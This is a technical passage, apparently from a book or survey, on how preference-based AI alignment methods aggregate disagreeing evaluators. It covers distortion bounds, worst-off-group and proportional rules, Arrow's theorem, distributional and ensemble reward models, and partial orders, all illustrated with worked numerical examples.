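Majority rules ignore how much each person gains or loses. Many designers would rather maximise the average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons don't reveal this average when people always choose what they prefer. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the proof to people whose choices vary by chance, and ask what extra data would help.

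The smallest useful addition is a link between two judgements by the same person. It allows the designer to estimate how far people differ from each other:

variation between people = P(one person prefers A both times) − P(A preferred)²

If 60 per cent of evaluators always prefer Y to X and the rest never do, this comes to 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. If every evaluator has a 60 per cent chance of preferring W to X each time, it is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0. Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to correct the win rates that DPO predicts, which moves the policy closer to the average-utility optimum, but not all the way. If the linked judgements concern different pairs, a model has to infer how the same person would judge one pair twice.

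If the designer can sort people into types and have every type judge every pair of responses, an exact method can recover the average difference in value between two responses by keeping only the cases in which all types agree. Suppose response A is worth 3 points more than B to one type and 1 point less to an equally large type, so the average difference is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both types choose A about 25.6 per cent of the time and both choose B about 3.5 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 7.4, or e². The exponent, 2, is the sum of the two differences, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average.

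This method leaves 71 per cent of the judgements unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no exact method that trains the policy directly can use them. The method also requires that people sometimes choose the option they like less, because if each type always chose its favourite, the two types would never agree on this pair and the method would have nothing to learn from.

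They tested the idea with Llama-3-8B on chatbot comparisons, which they relabelled for three invented types of evaluator who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for reward models and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO. To get the agreed labels, they kept sampling judgements until all three types agreed, so the better results also relied on many more judgements.

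Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method for designers who know the types. They can train one reward model per type, average the scores, and use the average to relabel the data. This uses every judgement but requires training and storing several models.

### How much benefit comparisons can hide

A designer with only anonymous comparisons can still ask how bad the result might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion:

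distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the policy might deliver only half the benefit that was available. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses A over B with probability σ(β × difference in utility), where a higher β means more reliable choices. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

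(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. Nash learning matches this bound, with or without a limit on drift from the reference model. For standard reward training without such a limit, they prove that distortion is at most the square of the bound.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Proven ceiling for standard training, no drift limit |
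|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Their proof of the lower bound uses a population much like the customers of the college chatbot. With β set to 5, just under 20 per cent of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority almost always choose the special response, while the majority lean only weakly against it. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from the comparisons, because every pair of responses splits evenly.

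The guarantee for Nash learning holds because its policy wins at least half the time against every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The shape of the logistic curve then limits how much higher that policy's average utility can be.

How often people waver thus indicates how strongly they feel. In the college example, if everyone always chooses their favourite, comparisons split 80 to 20 against mentioning the Pell Grant. Suppose instead that the designer rescales a student's 10 points to 1 and a richer customer's 1 point to 0.1, and that people choose with β = 5. The richer customers then choose their favourite only 62 per cent of the time, and 50.07 per cent of all comparisons favour mentioning the grant, so Nash learning would narrowly favour it too. At β = 10, only 41.5 per cent of comparisons favour mentioning the grant, and Nash learning would favour leaving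 it out.

A designer who keeps only firm judgements or majority labels therefore discards the evidence on which these guarantees rest. But using that evidence depends on the assumption that higher stakes make everyone's choices more reliable to the same degree. If one group answers in a hurry, for example, it would wrongly appear to have weak preferences.

Standard training can do much worse when the policy must stay close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c, in which nearly all comparisons involve c but the reference model almost never produces it. Training scores a and b mainly by their record against c, and can therefore rank b above a even though a has far higher average utility. The policy can't move to c, so it produces b. In such cases distortion grows exponentially with β. The construction relies on a mismatch between the responses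 people compare and those the model produces. How badly standard training can do without that mismatch is an open question, but avoiding the mismatch is a sensible precaution.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A policy with a high average reward can still give one group of evaluators very little. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) is meant to prevent this. It sorts evaluators into groups by their comparisons, learns a reward for each group, and trains the policy to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups.

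Some later methods instead minimise the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a low training loss isn't the same as a benefit to users. A group whose members split 60 to 40 on a pair has a loss of at least 0.67 on it whatever the model learns, while a unanimous group's loss can fall to almost zero. Minimising the largest loss may therefore prioritise the group with the most internal disagreement over the group that the policy serves worst.

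The college example shows how much the rules can differ. If the policy mentions the grant with probability p, richer customers gain 1 − p points on average and low-income students gain 10p. The two gains are equal when p is 1/11, and any other value leaves one group with less. The average over all customers is 0.8 + 1.2p, which is highest when p is 1. The majority and proportional rows are calculated on the assumption that everyone always chooses her favourite.

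| Rule | Mentions the grant | Richer customers | Low-income students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | Never | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Worst-off group | 1 time in 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Proportional rule | 1 time in 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.04 |
| Average utility | Always | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Under the worst-off rule, the model mentions the grant less often than under the proportional rule. Low-income students gain so much from each mention that if the model mentioned the grant in more than one in eleven answers, richer customers would become the worse-off group. The two groups are equally well off only on average, since ten out of eleven low-income students who ask once will hear nothing about the grant.

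The results of the worst-off rule and the average-utility rule both depend on the claim that 10 points for a student are worth ten times as much as 1 point for a richer customer. If the designer instead rates each group's favourite at 1 and its other option at 0, the worst-off rule produces a policy that mentions the grant half the time, and the average-utility rule produces one that never does. Comparisons alone can't settle which scale is right, because that requires a judgement about what different people's gains are worth.

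Another weakness of the worst-off rule is that its result can change even when no one's comparisons do. If low-income students value both kinds of content 1 point more, their comparisons stay the same, and the policy that maximizes average utility still mentions the grant every time. But richer customers are now the worse-off group from the start, so the policy chosen by the worst-off rule never mentions it. More generally, Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule for combining rewards must be a weighted sum if it is to rank responses the same way under every set of rewards that fits the data. This excludes both the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities.

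A defender of the worst-off rule can answer that the designer should set the zero point another way, such as by measuring gains from the current policy. The result then depends heavily on the starting point. For example, if the current policy mentions the grant half the time, any change makes one group worse off, so the rule leaves the policy as it is.

When a user's group is known, the system may not need to trade one group's preferences against another's. Brodkey and colleagues train a single policy that answers differently depending on the user's group. It achieves the best distortion bound from Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The bound approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give. In the college example, only customers who mention a low income would hear about the grant.

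The designer has to name the groups in advance. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1 per cent of users needs about ten times as many participants overall as one that makes up 10 per cent. In a test with ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on people's actual choices between texts. Shirali and colleagues say that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than taste. A drug dose is a plausible example.

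### Near-duplicates and proportional shares

Language models produce many responses that are almost the same, and the number of copies shouldn't decide which answer wins. The Borda count allows this to happen, as the example with Z, the padded version of X, showed. If the designer also adds a padded version of Y that every evaluator ranks just below Y, Y's wins rise to 11 and X's only to 9, so Y comes first. The maximal lottery is Y with or without this addition.

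*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard reward fitting isn't robust to near-copies, and proposes a robust version that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Its scores follow a weighted average of win rates, so it is still a form of Borda count, corrected for near-copies. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. The designer still has to define similarity. Z repeats the dose and warning in X, but all five evaluators think Z is worse, so treating the two as copies would hide a difference that people care about.

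How often responses appear in the data matters outside constructed examples too. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, showing some options more often than others could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

Neither the Borda count nor the maximal lottery gives a minority a share of the answers in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows this with two responses and a population split almost evenly between them. Unless something keeps the policy close to the reference model, standard training and Nash learning both give the slightly larger group's favourite every time, so a few people changing their minds would reverse every answer.

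A proportional rule avoids the jump. In its simplest form, it picks an evaluator at random and gives her favourite answer, so in the headache example it gives Y 60 per cent of the time and X 40 per cent. The designer must know that the split comes from evaluators disagreeing with each other rather than from each one choosing inconsistently. If all five evaluators mildly prefer W to X and each choose W 60 per cent of the time, a rule that copies the counts would give X 40 per cent of the time, even though none of them prefers it.

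Proportionality also gives small groups their share regardless of what they prefer. If 1 per cent of evaluators favoured a response recommending a dangerous dose, one user in a hundred would receive that response. The rule suits matters of taste better than safety, unless the designer first removes responses that no user should see.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that people often cite as proof that no good way of merging preferences exists. It concerns rules that turn any possible collection of individual rankings into one complete group ranking. With three or more options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

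- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting works for the headache example, but the theorem applies to rules that must handle every collection of rankings, including those in which majority preferences form a cycle. It doesn't show that any particular dataset will cause a problem.

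Each rule in this section gives up one of Arrow's conditions or works outside his setting. The Borda count drops independence, which is why Z can change the order of X and Y. Average utility uses the strength of preferences, which rankings leave out. A maximal lottery returns probabilities instead of a ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked.

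Dai and Fleisig warn against reading the theorem as proof that direct public input can't work. In their view, the conditions a rule should meet depend on the decision. Independence matters a lot if a developer can choose which responses enter the comparisons, and less if the set is fixed and everyone has ranked every response in it.

### Who should choose the rule

The four rules in the college table produce policies that mention the grant anywhere from never to always, for the same customers with the same preferences. The data can't determine which rule is right. Shirali and colleagues conclude that the choice is a social and policy question, not purely a technical one, and that a policymaker might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that training losses already act as voting rules, often without anyone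 examining the values behind them. On this view, a developer who picks a loss for convenience has made a political decision without telling the people it affects.

Two mathematical results narrow the options, but each starts from a value judgement about what the rule should achieve. Shirali and colleagues exclude the worst-off rule because they require a rule whose answer stays the same for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues find Nash learning optimal when success is measured by average utility.

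Personalised answers reduce the number of conflicts, but they don't remove the need for a common rule, because somebody must still decide which groups to recognise and which questions get the same answer for everyone. A public vote on the rule would itself need a voting rule. This doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because people can often agree on a procedure, or rule out a bad one, while disagreeing about the outcome.

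Developers have begun to consult the public, but they have not put a formal rule to a vote. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people on how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that describes its models' intended behaviour. It reported broad agreement and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. People can read and dispute a written document more easily than a loss function. But the company decided which disagreements would lead to a change, so the process has none of the guarantees of a formal rule.

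Shirali and colleagues argue that developers should treat the trained policy as a tool for making decisions, not as evidence of what people collectively want. This caution applies even when developers have consulted the public. To make the choice of rule easier to contest, a designer can apply several rules to the same disputed prompts before training. The designer can then show the resulting answers, along with the assumed utilities and groups, to the people they will affect.

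## Predicting a spread of rewards instead of one score

Users send prompts that no evaluator has judged. To apply a voting rule to one of these prompts, a designer must predict how people would split over the responses. Single scores can predict this split badly, as in the headache example. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response from its text, without information about who will judge it.

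A model can predict a spread of rewards because disagreement follows patterns in the text. If evaluators repeatedly disagree about answers that name a drug dose, the model can learn to expect disagreement about such answers, but it can't predict which person would take which side.

### A bell curve or a row of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions in 2023 under the name distributional preference learning. In the mean-and-variance version, the model returns a mean and a standard deviation (sd) for each response. Together they describe a bell curve of the rewards that the response would get as the hidden context varies. To predict a comparison, the model treats each reward as a random draw from its curve:

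P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (mean(A) − mean(B)) / √(sd(A)² + sd(B)²) )

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the evaluator's actual choice. Wider curves bring the prediction closer to 50 per cent, so training widens the curves of responses that evaluators keep disagreeing about.

In the headache example, suppose X has a mean of 1 and Z a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, while Y has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 10.

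| Pair | Evaluators who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Z | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| Y against X | 60% | 42% | 58% |
| Y against Z | 60% | 78% | 62% |

The bell curves come within two points of every split, and raising Y's mean and standard deviation together would bring them closer. But the formula treats the two rewards as independent, so it can only fit these splits by assigning nearly all the disagreement to Y. The evaluators may instead disagree about X and Z, which both give a dose. A designer who read the curves literally would conclude that people disagree about withholding the dose but not about giving it.

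The categorical version predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced rewards. The chance that A is preferred to B is the chance that A's reward is higher, plus half the chance that the two rewards are equal. With possible rewards of 1 to 4, X could always get 3 and Z always 2, while Y gets 4 with 60 per cent probability and 1 with 40 per cent. These rewards reproduce all three splits exactly. The calculation uses only the order of the rewards, so comparisons can't test the assumption that they are evenly spaced.

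### Checking a dataset for hidden context

The predicted spreads also give a measure for the whole dataset, called explained variance:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

An r² of 1 means that the text accounts for all the variation in reward, and any lower value is attributed to hidden context. In the four-value example, r² is only 0.21 because the means are close together (3, 2.8 and 2) and Y varies so much.

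Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on HH-RLHF, using the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels as in their experiment with single scores.

| Labels used in training | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² on the mixed data, although neither had information about which instruction applied. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other, so a designer with one dataset of unknown origin can't diagnose hidden context from a single r². It would be more informative to split the data by a suspected cause, such as the version of the instructions, and see whether r² rises within each part.

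The same experiment showed an early use for the predicted spread. When the researchers ranked responses by a very low point on the predicted distribution, the categorical model ranked the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt higher about half as often as the standard model did, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. When they ranked responses by the mean, both distributional models did slightly worse than the standard model, so the gain came from caution about contested answers. The test used reward models and attacks from 2023 and is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

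### Adding ties and strength of preference

The 2023 loss uses only the winner of each comparison. Zhang and colleagues used the other answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by dividing reward differences into intervals. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The model then predicts the share of evaluators who give each answer, and training brings these predictions close to the actual shares.

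Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the two rewards vary independently. Someone who likes one response will probably like a similar one, so the difference between their rewards varies less than the rewards themselves:

variance of the difference = sd(A)² + sd(B)² − 2ρ × sd(A) × sd(B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The table shows its effect when A's mean is 0.5 above B's and both standard deviations are 1.

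| Predicted answer | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 24% | 16% |
| A slightly better | 26% | 34% |
| Tie | 26% | 34% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 14% |
| B significantly better | 8% | 2% |

The researchers set ρ for each pair to the share of evaluators who called it a tie, multiplied by a constant they tuned. A new pair has no record of ties, so ρ is available only during training.

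Unlike the 2023 categorical model, theirs learns from scores instead of comparisons. It predicts what share of evaluators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. Training it requires responses that several people have scored, so the researchers could use only HelpSteer2.

### How well the predictions find contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models could identify pairs of responses on which evaluators had significant preferences in opposite directions. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. Accuracy in the table is how often the model gave the higher average score to the response an evaluator chose.

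| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, several models | 64–66% | 0.40–0.49 | 67–68% | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new training | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Categorical | not tested | not tested | 66% | 0.65 |

The single scores were no better than guessing at finding disagreement. The 2023 loss did slightly better but lost most of its accuracy in predicting which response people prefer, while the new training kept that accuracy.

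Even the best result, 0.65, is modest. Suppose 15 per cent of pairs are contested, as in HelpSteer2, and the designer flags the 15 per cent that the model rates most divisive. If the ratings of contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 28 per cent of the flagged pairs will be contested. That is nearly twice the rate from random flagging, but most flags are still wrong and most contested pairs go unflagged. Each test set had only 500 pairs, so the reported results, including the 0.65, are uncertain by roughly 0.07 in either direction.

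Predictions may be more useful for finding whole types of divisive prompt. Zhang and colleagues applied the categorical model to WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, and read the 50 prompts whose answers it rated most divisive. In 21 of them the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were ambiguous. They didn't read a comparison sample of other prompts, so we can't tell how much better than chance the model did.

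### Why comparisons don't determine the spread

Suppose response A has a mean of 2, response B has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The mean-and-variance formula gives A a 76 per cent chance of winning. If all four numbers double, the chance stays the same because the difference between the means and the width of the curves both double. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number never changes a predicted comparison. Adding the same number to every mean doesn't change one either. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the scaling problem because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

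A standard deviation of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and a rule such as "ask a person when the standard deviation exceeds 1.5" would depend on whatever scale training happened to produce. The multiplier can even differ from prompt to prompt, because evaluators compare only responses to the same prompt, so a wider curve for a medical answer than for a poem doesn't show that people disagree more about the medical answer.

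The intervals that Zhang and colleagues use solve part of the problem by fixing the scale of the rewards, provided that evaluators mean roughly the same thing by "slightly better". If every mean and standard deviation doubled, fewer reward differences would fall below 0.5, and the model would predict fewer ties than evaluators report. The average level of the rewards remains arbitrary.

Fang and colleagues fix both with anchor labels, which sort individual responses into poor, middling and good by two thresholds, t₁ and t₂. The shares of judgements above each threshold determine the curve. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to those shares. Then:

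sd = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = t₁ + sd × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84 per cent of judgements put a response above the lower threshold while 50 per cent put it above the higher one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1. If 98 per cent had put it above the lower threshold, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 1. The method relies on evaluators sharing the two thresholds, so a strict evaluator and a lenient one would produce a spread even if they ranked all responses identically.

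In simulations with known means and spreads, the anchored model recovered both. On real data, the researchers tested it mainly by accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref scored 71.7 per cent with Bradley–Terry training, 73.2 per cent with unanchored bell curves and between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent with anchors. Anchors did not clearly help the model with 8 billion parameters trained on HelpSteer2, which scored 87.6 to 88.8 per cent with them and 88.2 per cent without.

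The anchored models may be more accurate because they learned from a more accurate model. The anchors added new information about quality, which came from an existing reward model or from two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The existing reward model alone scored 93.1 per cent on the benchmark, more than any of the anchored models. A better-defined spread is probably not the main reason for the higher accuracy, because fixing the scale can't by itself correct a wrong ranking. Doubling all the numbers, for example, doesn't change which response has the higher mean.

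These anchors also contain no human disagreement, because each source gave one verdict per response, and the researchers discarded every pair on which the votes split evenly. The simulations support the mathematics, but a designer who wants the spread to reflect disagreement among people would need several people to label each response.

### Two camps under one curve

A bell curve has a single peak, so it cannot show when opinions about a response cluster around two scores. Suppose evaluators 3, 4 and 5 give Y a score of 5 out of 5, and evaluators 1 and 2 give it 1. The mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 1.96. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation puts 55 per cent of judgements between 1.5 and 4.5, although no evaluator gave a score in that range.

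Assuming the wrong shape for the spread of rewards can reverse a prediction. Three of the five evaluators would prefer Y to a response that everyone scores at 4, but under the bell curve, Y has only a 38 per cent chance of winning.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, predict a spread of scores without choosing its shape in advance, using diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. During training, they mix a recorded score with random noise, and the model learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the text. To score a new response, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one possible score. Repeating this 32 times produces a sample of scores that can have one or more peaks.

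Researchers compared scores sampled from a diffusion model with the ratings that several people had given each response in HelpSteer2. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of rating points the predicted scores would have to move to match the real ones. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 for the diffusion model and 1.03 for both a single score and a fixed distribution that ignored the response. For correctness, the diffusion model again had the lowest distance, but the fixed distribution came closer on two other measures. The comparison didn't include a trained mean-and-variance or categorical model, so it doesn't establish that the diffusion model did better because it could predict distributions of different shapes.

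The samples had separate peaks for 63.2 per cent of the responses that received both low and high ratings from people, and for 37.6 per cent of those whose ratings lay within one point of each other. The model thus responds to disagreement, but it often predicts opposing groups of evaluators where the ratings show none.

The evidence that people form camps over individual responses is weak. Wang and colleagues found separated clusters in 28.2 per cent of the sets of helpfulness ratings, but each response had only a few ratings. Even if a population's opinions had one peak, with 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of people choosing the five possible ratings in order, three people drawn at random would leave an empty rating between their scores 40 per cent of the time. Confirming two camps requires many more ratings per response, or repeated judgements from the same people.

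A second version of the model trains on comparisons alone, which contain no scores to reconstruct, so the researchers assigned fixed, made-up rewards, one point apart, to the winner and loser of every pair. The resulting distribution mostly reflects how predictable the winner is and shouldn't be read as a measure of how much people value the response.

### Disagreement among people and ignorance in the model

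A wide spread of predicted rewards can mean that people would disagree about a response, or that the model can't predict the score they would all agree on. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their spread to capture only effects of hidden context, which would remain even with unlimited data.

The loss doesn't enforce that distinction. Suppose evaluators compare pairs of solutions to maths problems, and one solution in each pair contains an error that every evaluator notices but the model can't detect. The evaluators are unanimous on every pair, but the winner looks random to the model, so it minimises the loss by giving each solution a 50 per cent chance of winning. Collecting five judgements per pair and training on all of them doesn't help, because the 5–0 and 0–5 results average out to the same even split.

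Wang and colleagues treat their model's spread both as a picture of human disagreement and as a way to decide when to distrust the model. On a set of benchmarks with right answers, including maths and programming, they dropped the 30 per cent of decisions where the leading responses' scores overlapped most. Accuracy on the remaining decisions rose by 2.8 points on average, and by 6.2 points on the maths benchmark. Differences of taste can't explain mistakes on these benchmarks, so at least part of the spread reflects the model's own uncertainty.

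The anchored models also mix the two. Their human votes contain disagreement, but the spread they learn from another reward model's verdicts mainly reflects how hard those verdicts are to predict from the text.

Training several copies of the model on different random samples of the data can show some of the cases where knowledge is missing. If the copies predict different splits for a pair, more data would probably help. If they all predict an even split, they may still be making the same mistake, and only new judgements from several people can show whether evaluators really disagree. A better model or an expert can help when knowledge is missing, but neither will remove a real disagreement.

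### Ensembles that vote like the evaluators

A separate spread for each response doesn't record which opinions are held by the same people. In the four-value example, the model can't represent that the people who dislike Y are the same ones who prefer Z to it, whereas an ensemble of complete reward models can.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each member of the ensemble a weight. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the members that score a response higher have a share of the total weight equal to the share of evaluators who prefer that response. Two members are enough in the headache example. One ranks X, Z, Y and has a weight of 40 per cent, and the other ranks Y, X, Z and has a weight of 60 per cent.

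Finding an ensemble that reproduces the true shares exactly is computationally hard in general, even for a single prompt with every share known, but a small ensemble can approximate them. If each of k equally weighted members copies a randomly drawn evaluator, the average squared error on a pair is at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points, regardless of the population's size.

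In practice, nobody has the evaluators' full rewards to copy, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one member at a time. They train the first member on the observed vote shares and each later member on the ensemble's remaining error, then adjust all the weights. The method requires several evaluators per pair but does not require a record of who they are.

They tested ensembles of up to eight members on four datasets. Ensembles of two to four members already had a lower squared error than the best possible single model, one that always votes with the majority. That limit is easy to beat when evaluators often disagree. A reward model paired with an equally weighted copy whose scores are all reversed always votes 50–50 and contains no information, yet the pair beats the single-model limit whenever the average majority is below 75 per cent. The average majority was 63 per cent in MultiPref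 and 74 per cent in HelpSteer2. The result is more convincing on the other two datasets, where the average majority was 76 and 84 per cent, although the votes in one of them came from reward models instead of people.

An ensemble can match the evaluators' votes without its members matching real camps. If one evaluator ranks three responses X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X, they split evenly on every pair. Two evaluators who rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y also split evenly on every pair. An ensemble built on either pattern is therefore perfectly calibrated to both groups, even though Y is nobody's favourite in the first and half the group's favourite in the second. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and note that learning people's favourites would require them to rank or choose from larger sets.

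An ensemble may also contain a member with extreme views, and a developer would then train a policy from that member. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing members who disagree unusually often with the population does limited damage to calibration. The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot, because the threshold for an outlier is then so high that few or no members can exceed it. Frequent disagreement is also a poor test of whether a view is harmful, since the low-income students who want to hear about the Pell Grant could look like outliers too.

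### Rewards for a known person or group

Giving the reward model information about the evaluator as well as the text supplies some of the hidden context. The model can then give X a high score for evaluator 1 and a low one for evaluator 4. Developers can train a separate reward for each group, infer a person's tastes from a few of her comparisons, or describe her in the prompt and ask a language model to judge as she would.

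The first approach soon leaves too little data for each group. Five traits with four possible values each define 1,024 groups, so MultiPref's roughly 40,000 judgements would average about 39 per group, spread over 10,000 pairs. Using fewer traits gives each group more data but hides more differences within it. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that the same person's preferences change with the context.

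Inferring people's tastes from their own comparisons avoids sorting them into fixed groups. It requires an identifier that links each person's judgements, and enough judgements to show which earlier evaluators that person resembles. To work with little data, the methods sometimes rely on strong assumptions about how tastes vary. If a user hasn't judged anything yet, the guess about their tastes is based on the whole population.

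A description in the prompt needs the least data but carries the greatest risk of stereotyping. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that language models told to take on a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers and miss finer differences between groups. Generalizing about a group produces stereotypes even without such errors. If 70 per cent of older users prefer to be sent to a pharmacist, a reward that treats every older user as typical will be wrong about the other 30 per cent. A reward fitted closely to one person may instead lead the model to keep showing her what she already agrees with.

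A designer can combine the two approaches by predicting a spread within each group. The model would then still account for the 30 per cent, and would narrow its prediction for a particular user only as that user's choices accumulate.

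## Keeping a set of rankings and leaving some pairs uncompared

A designer who has a ranking for each evaluator or group can keep them all instead of merging them, and count one response as better than another only when every ranking places it higher. For the headache responses, this unanimous partial order contains only one judgement, that X is better than Z.

The partial order is always consistent because every ranking in the set is consistent. In the earlier three-way cycle, the evaluators don't all agree on any pair, so the partial order leaves all three responses unranked, whereas a single reward scores them as equally good.

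False answers also do less damage. Under the Borda count, evaluators 3, 4 and 5 could push Z above X by lying. Here the same lie only leaves the pair unranked, because evaluators 1 and 2 still prefer X. But one careless evaluator is enough to leave a pair unranked.

The designer has to decide how to treat ties. Suppose evaluator 5 calls X and Z equally good and the other four prefer X. A rule that requires everyone to prefer X leaves the pair unranked. Most of the theory uses a rule that requires everyone to find X at least as good and someone to find it better, which still ranks X above Z.

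### Utilities for incomplete preferences

Since a policy is a lottery over responses, the designer needs to compare lotteries as well as single responses. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied preferences over lotteries without assuming that people can rank every pair. He used one utility function that agrees with all the preferences a person has, but it also ranks the pairs on which she has none. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok solved that problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, state the model like this:

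A is at least as good as B if and only if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every utility function in the set

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes the theorem's conditions as necessary and sufficient for a person's preferences to have this form. They are the usual conditions of expected utility theory without completeness. Preferences must be transitive, and small changes in the probabilities must not change a preference abruptly. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if A is at least as good as B, then A mixed with a third lottery is at least as good as B mixed with that lottery in the same proportion.

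Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 value X at 10, Z at 8 and Y at 0, while the other three value Y at 10, X at 5 and Z at 0. A policy that always gives X is worth 10 to the first group and 5 to the second. A policy that gives Y 40 per cent of the time and Z 60 per cent of the time is worth, on average, 4.8 to the first group and 4 to the second. Both groups prefer the policy that always gives X, even though they disagree about whether X is better than Y.

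That result depends on how strongly people feel. If the designer knows only the rankings, a comparison of policies has to hold for every utility function consistent with those rankings. One policy then counts as better than another only if both give Y equally often and the better one gives X more often and Z less often. The rankings therefore don't determine how often a policy should name a dose.

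Different sets of utilities can also produce the same partial order. If both camps' utilities favour A, so does any weighted average of the two, and adding these averages to the set leaves the partial order unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the partial order whether there are moderates between the camps. For the same reason, a single reward that averages everyone's utilities with positive weights never contradicts the partial order and only adds rankings of pairs on which people disagree.

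The theorem also applies to a single person who is torn between X and Y, such as the sixth evaluator. If her preferences meet the conditions, some set of utilities describes them. But the set may be infinite, and its members need not match criteria she would name, such as usefulness and safety.

### Principles that run in a circle

Disagreement among evaluators is one reason to leave pairs unranked. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives another that would apply even with a single evaluator. He argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking as their objective. His examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice and software that allocates doctors' time.

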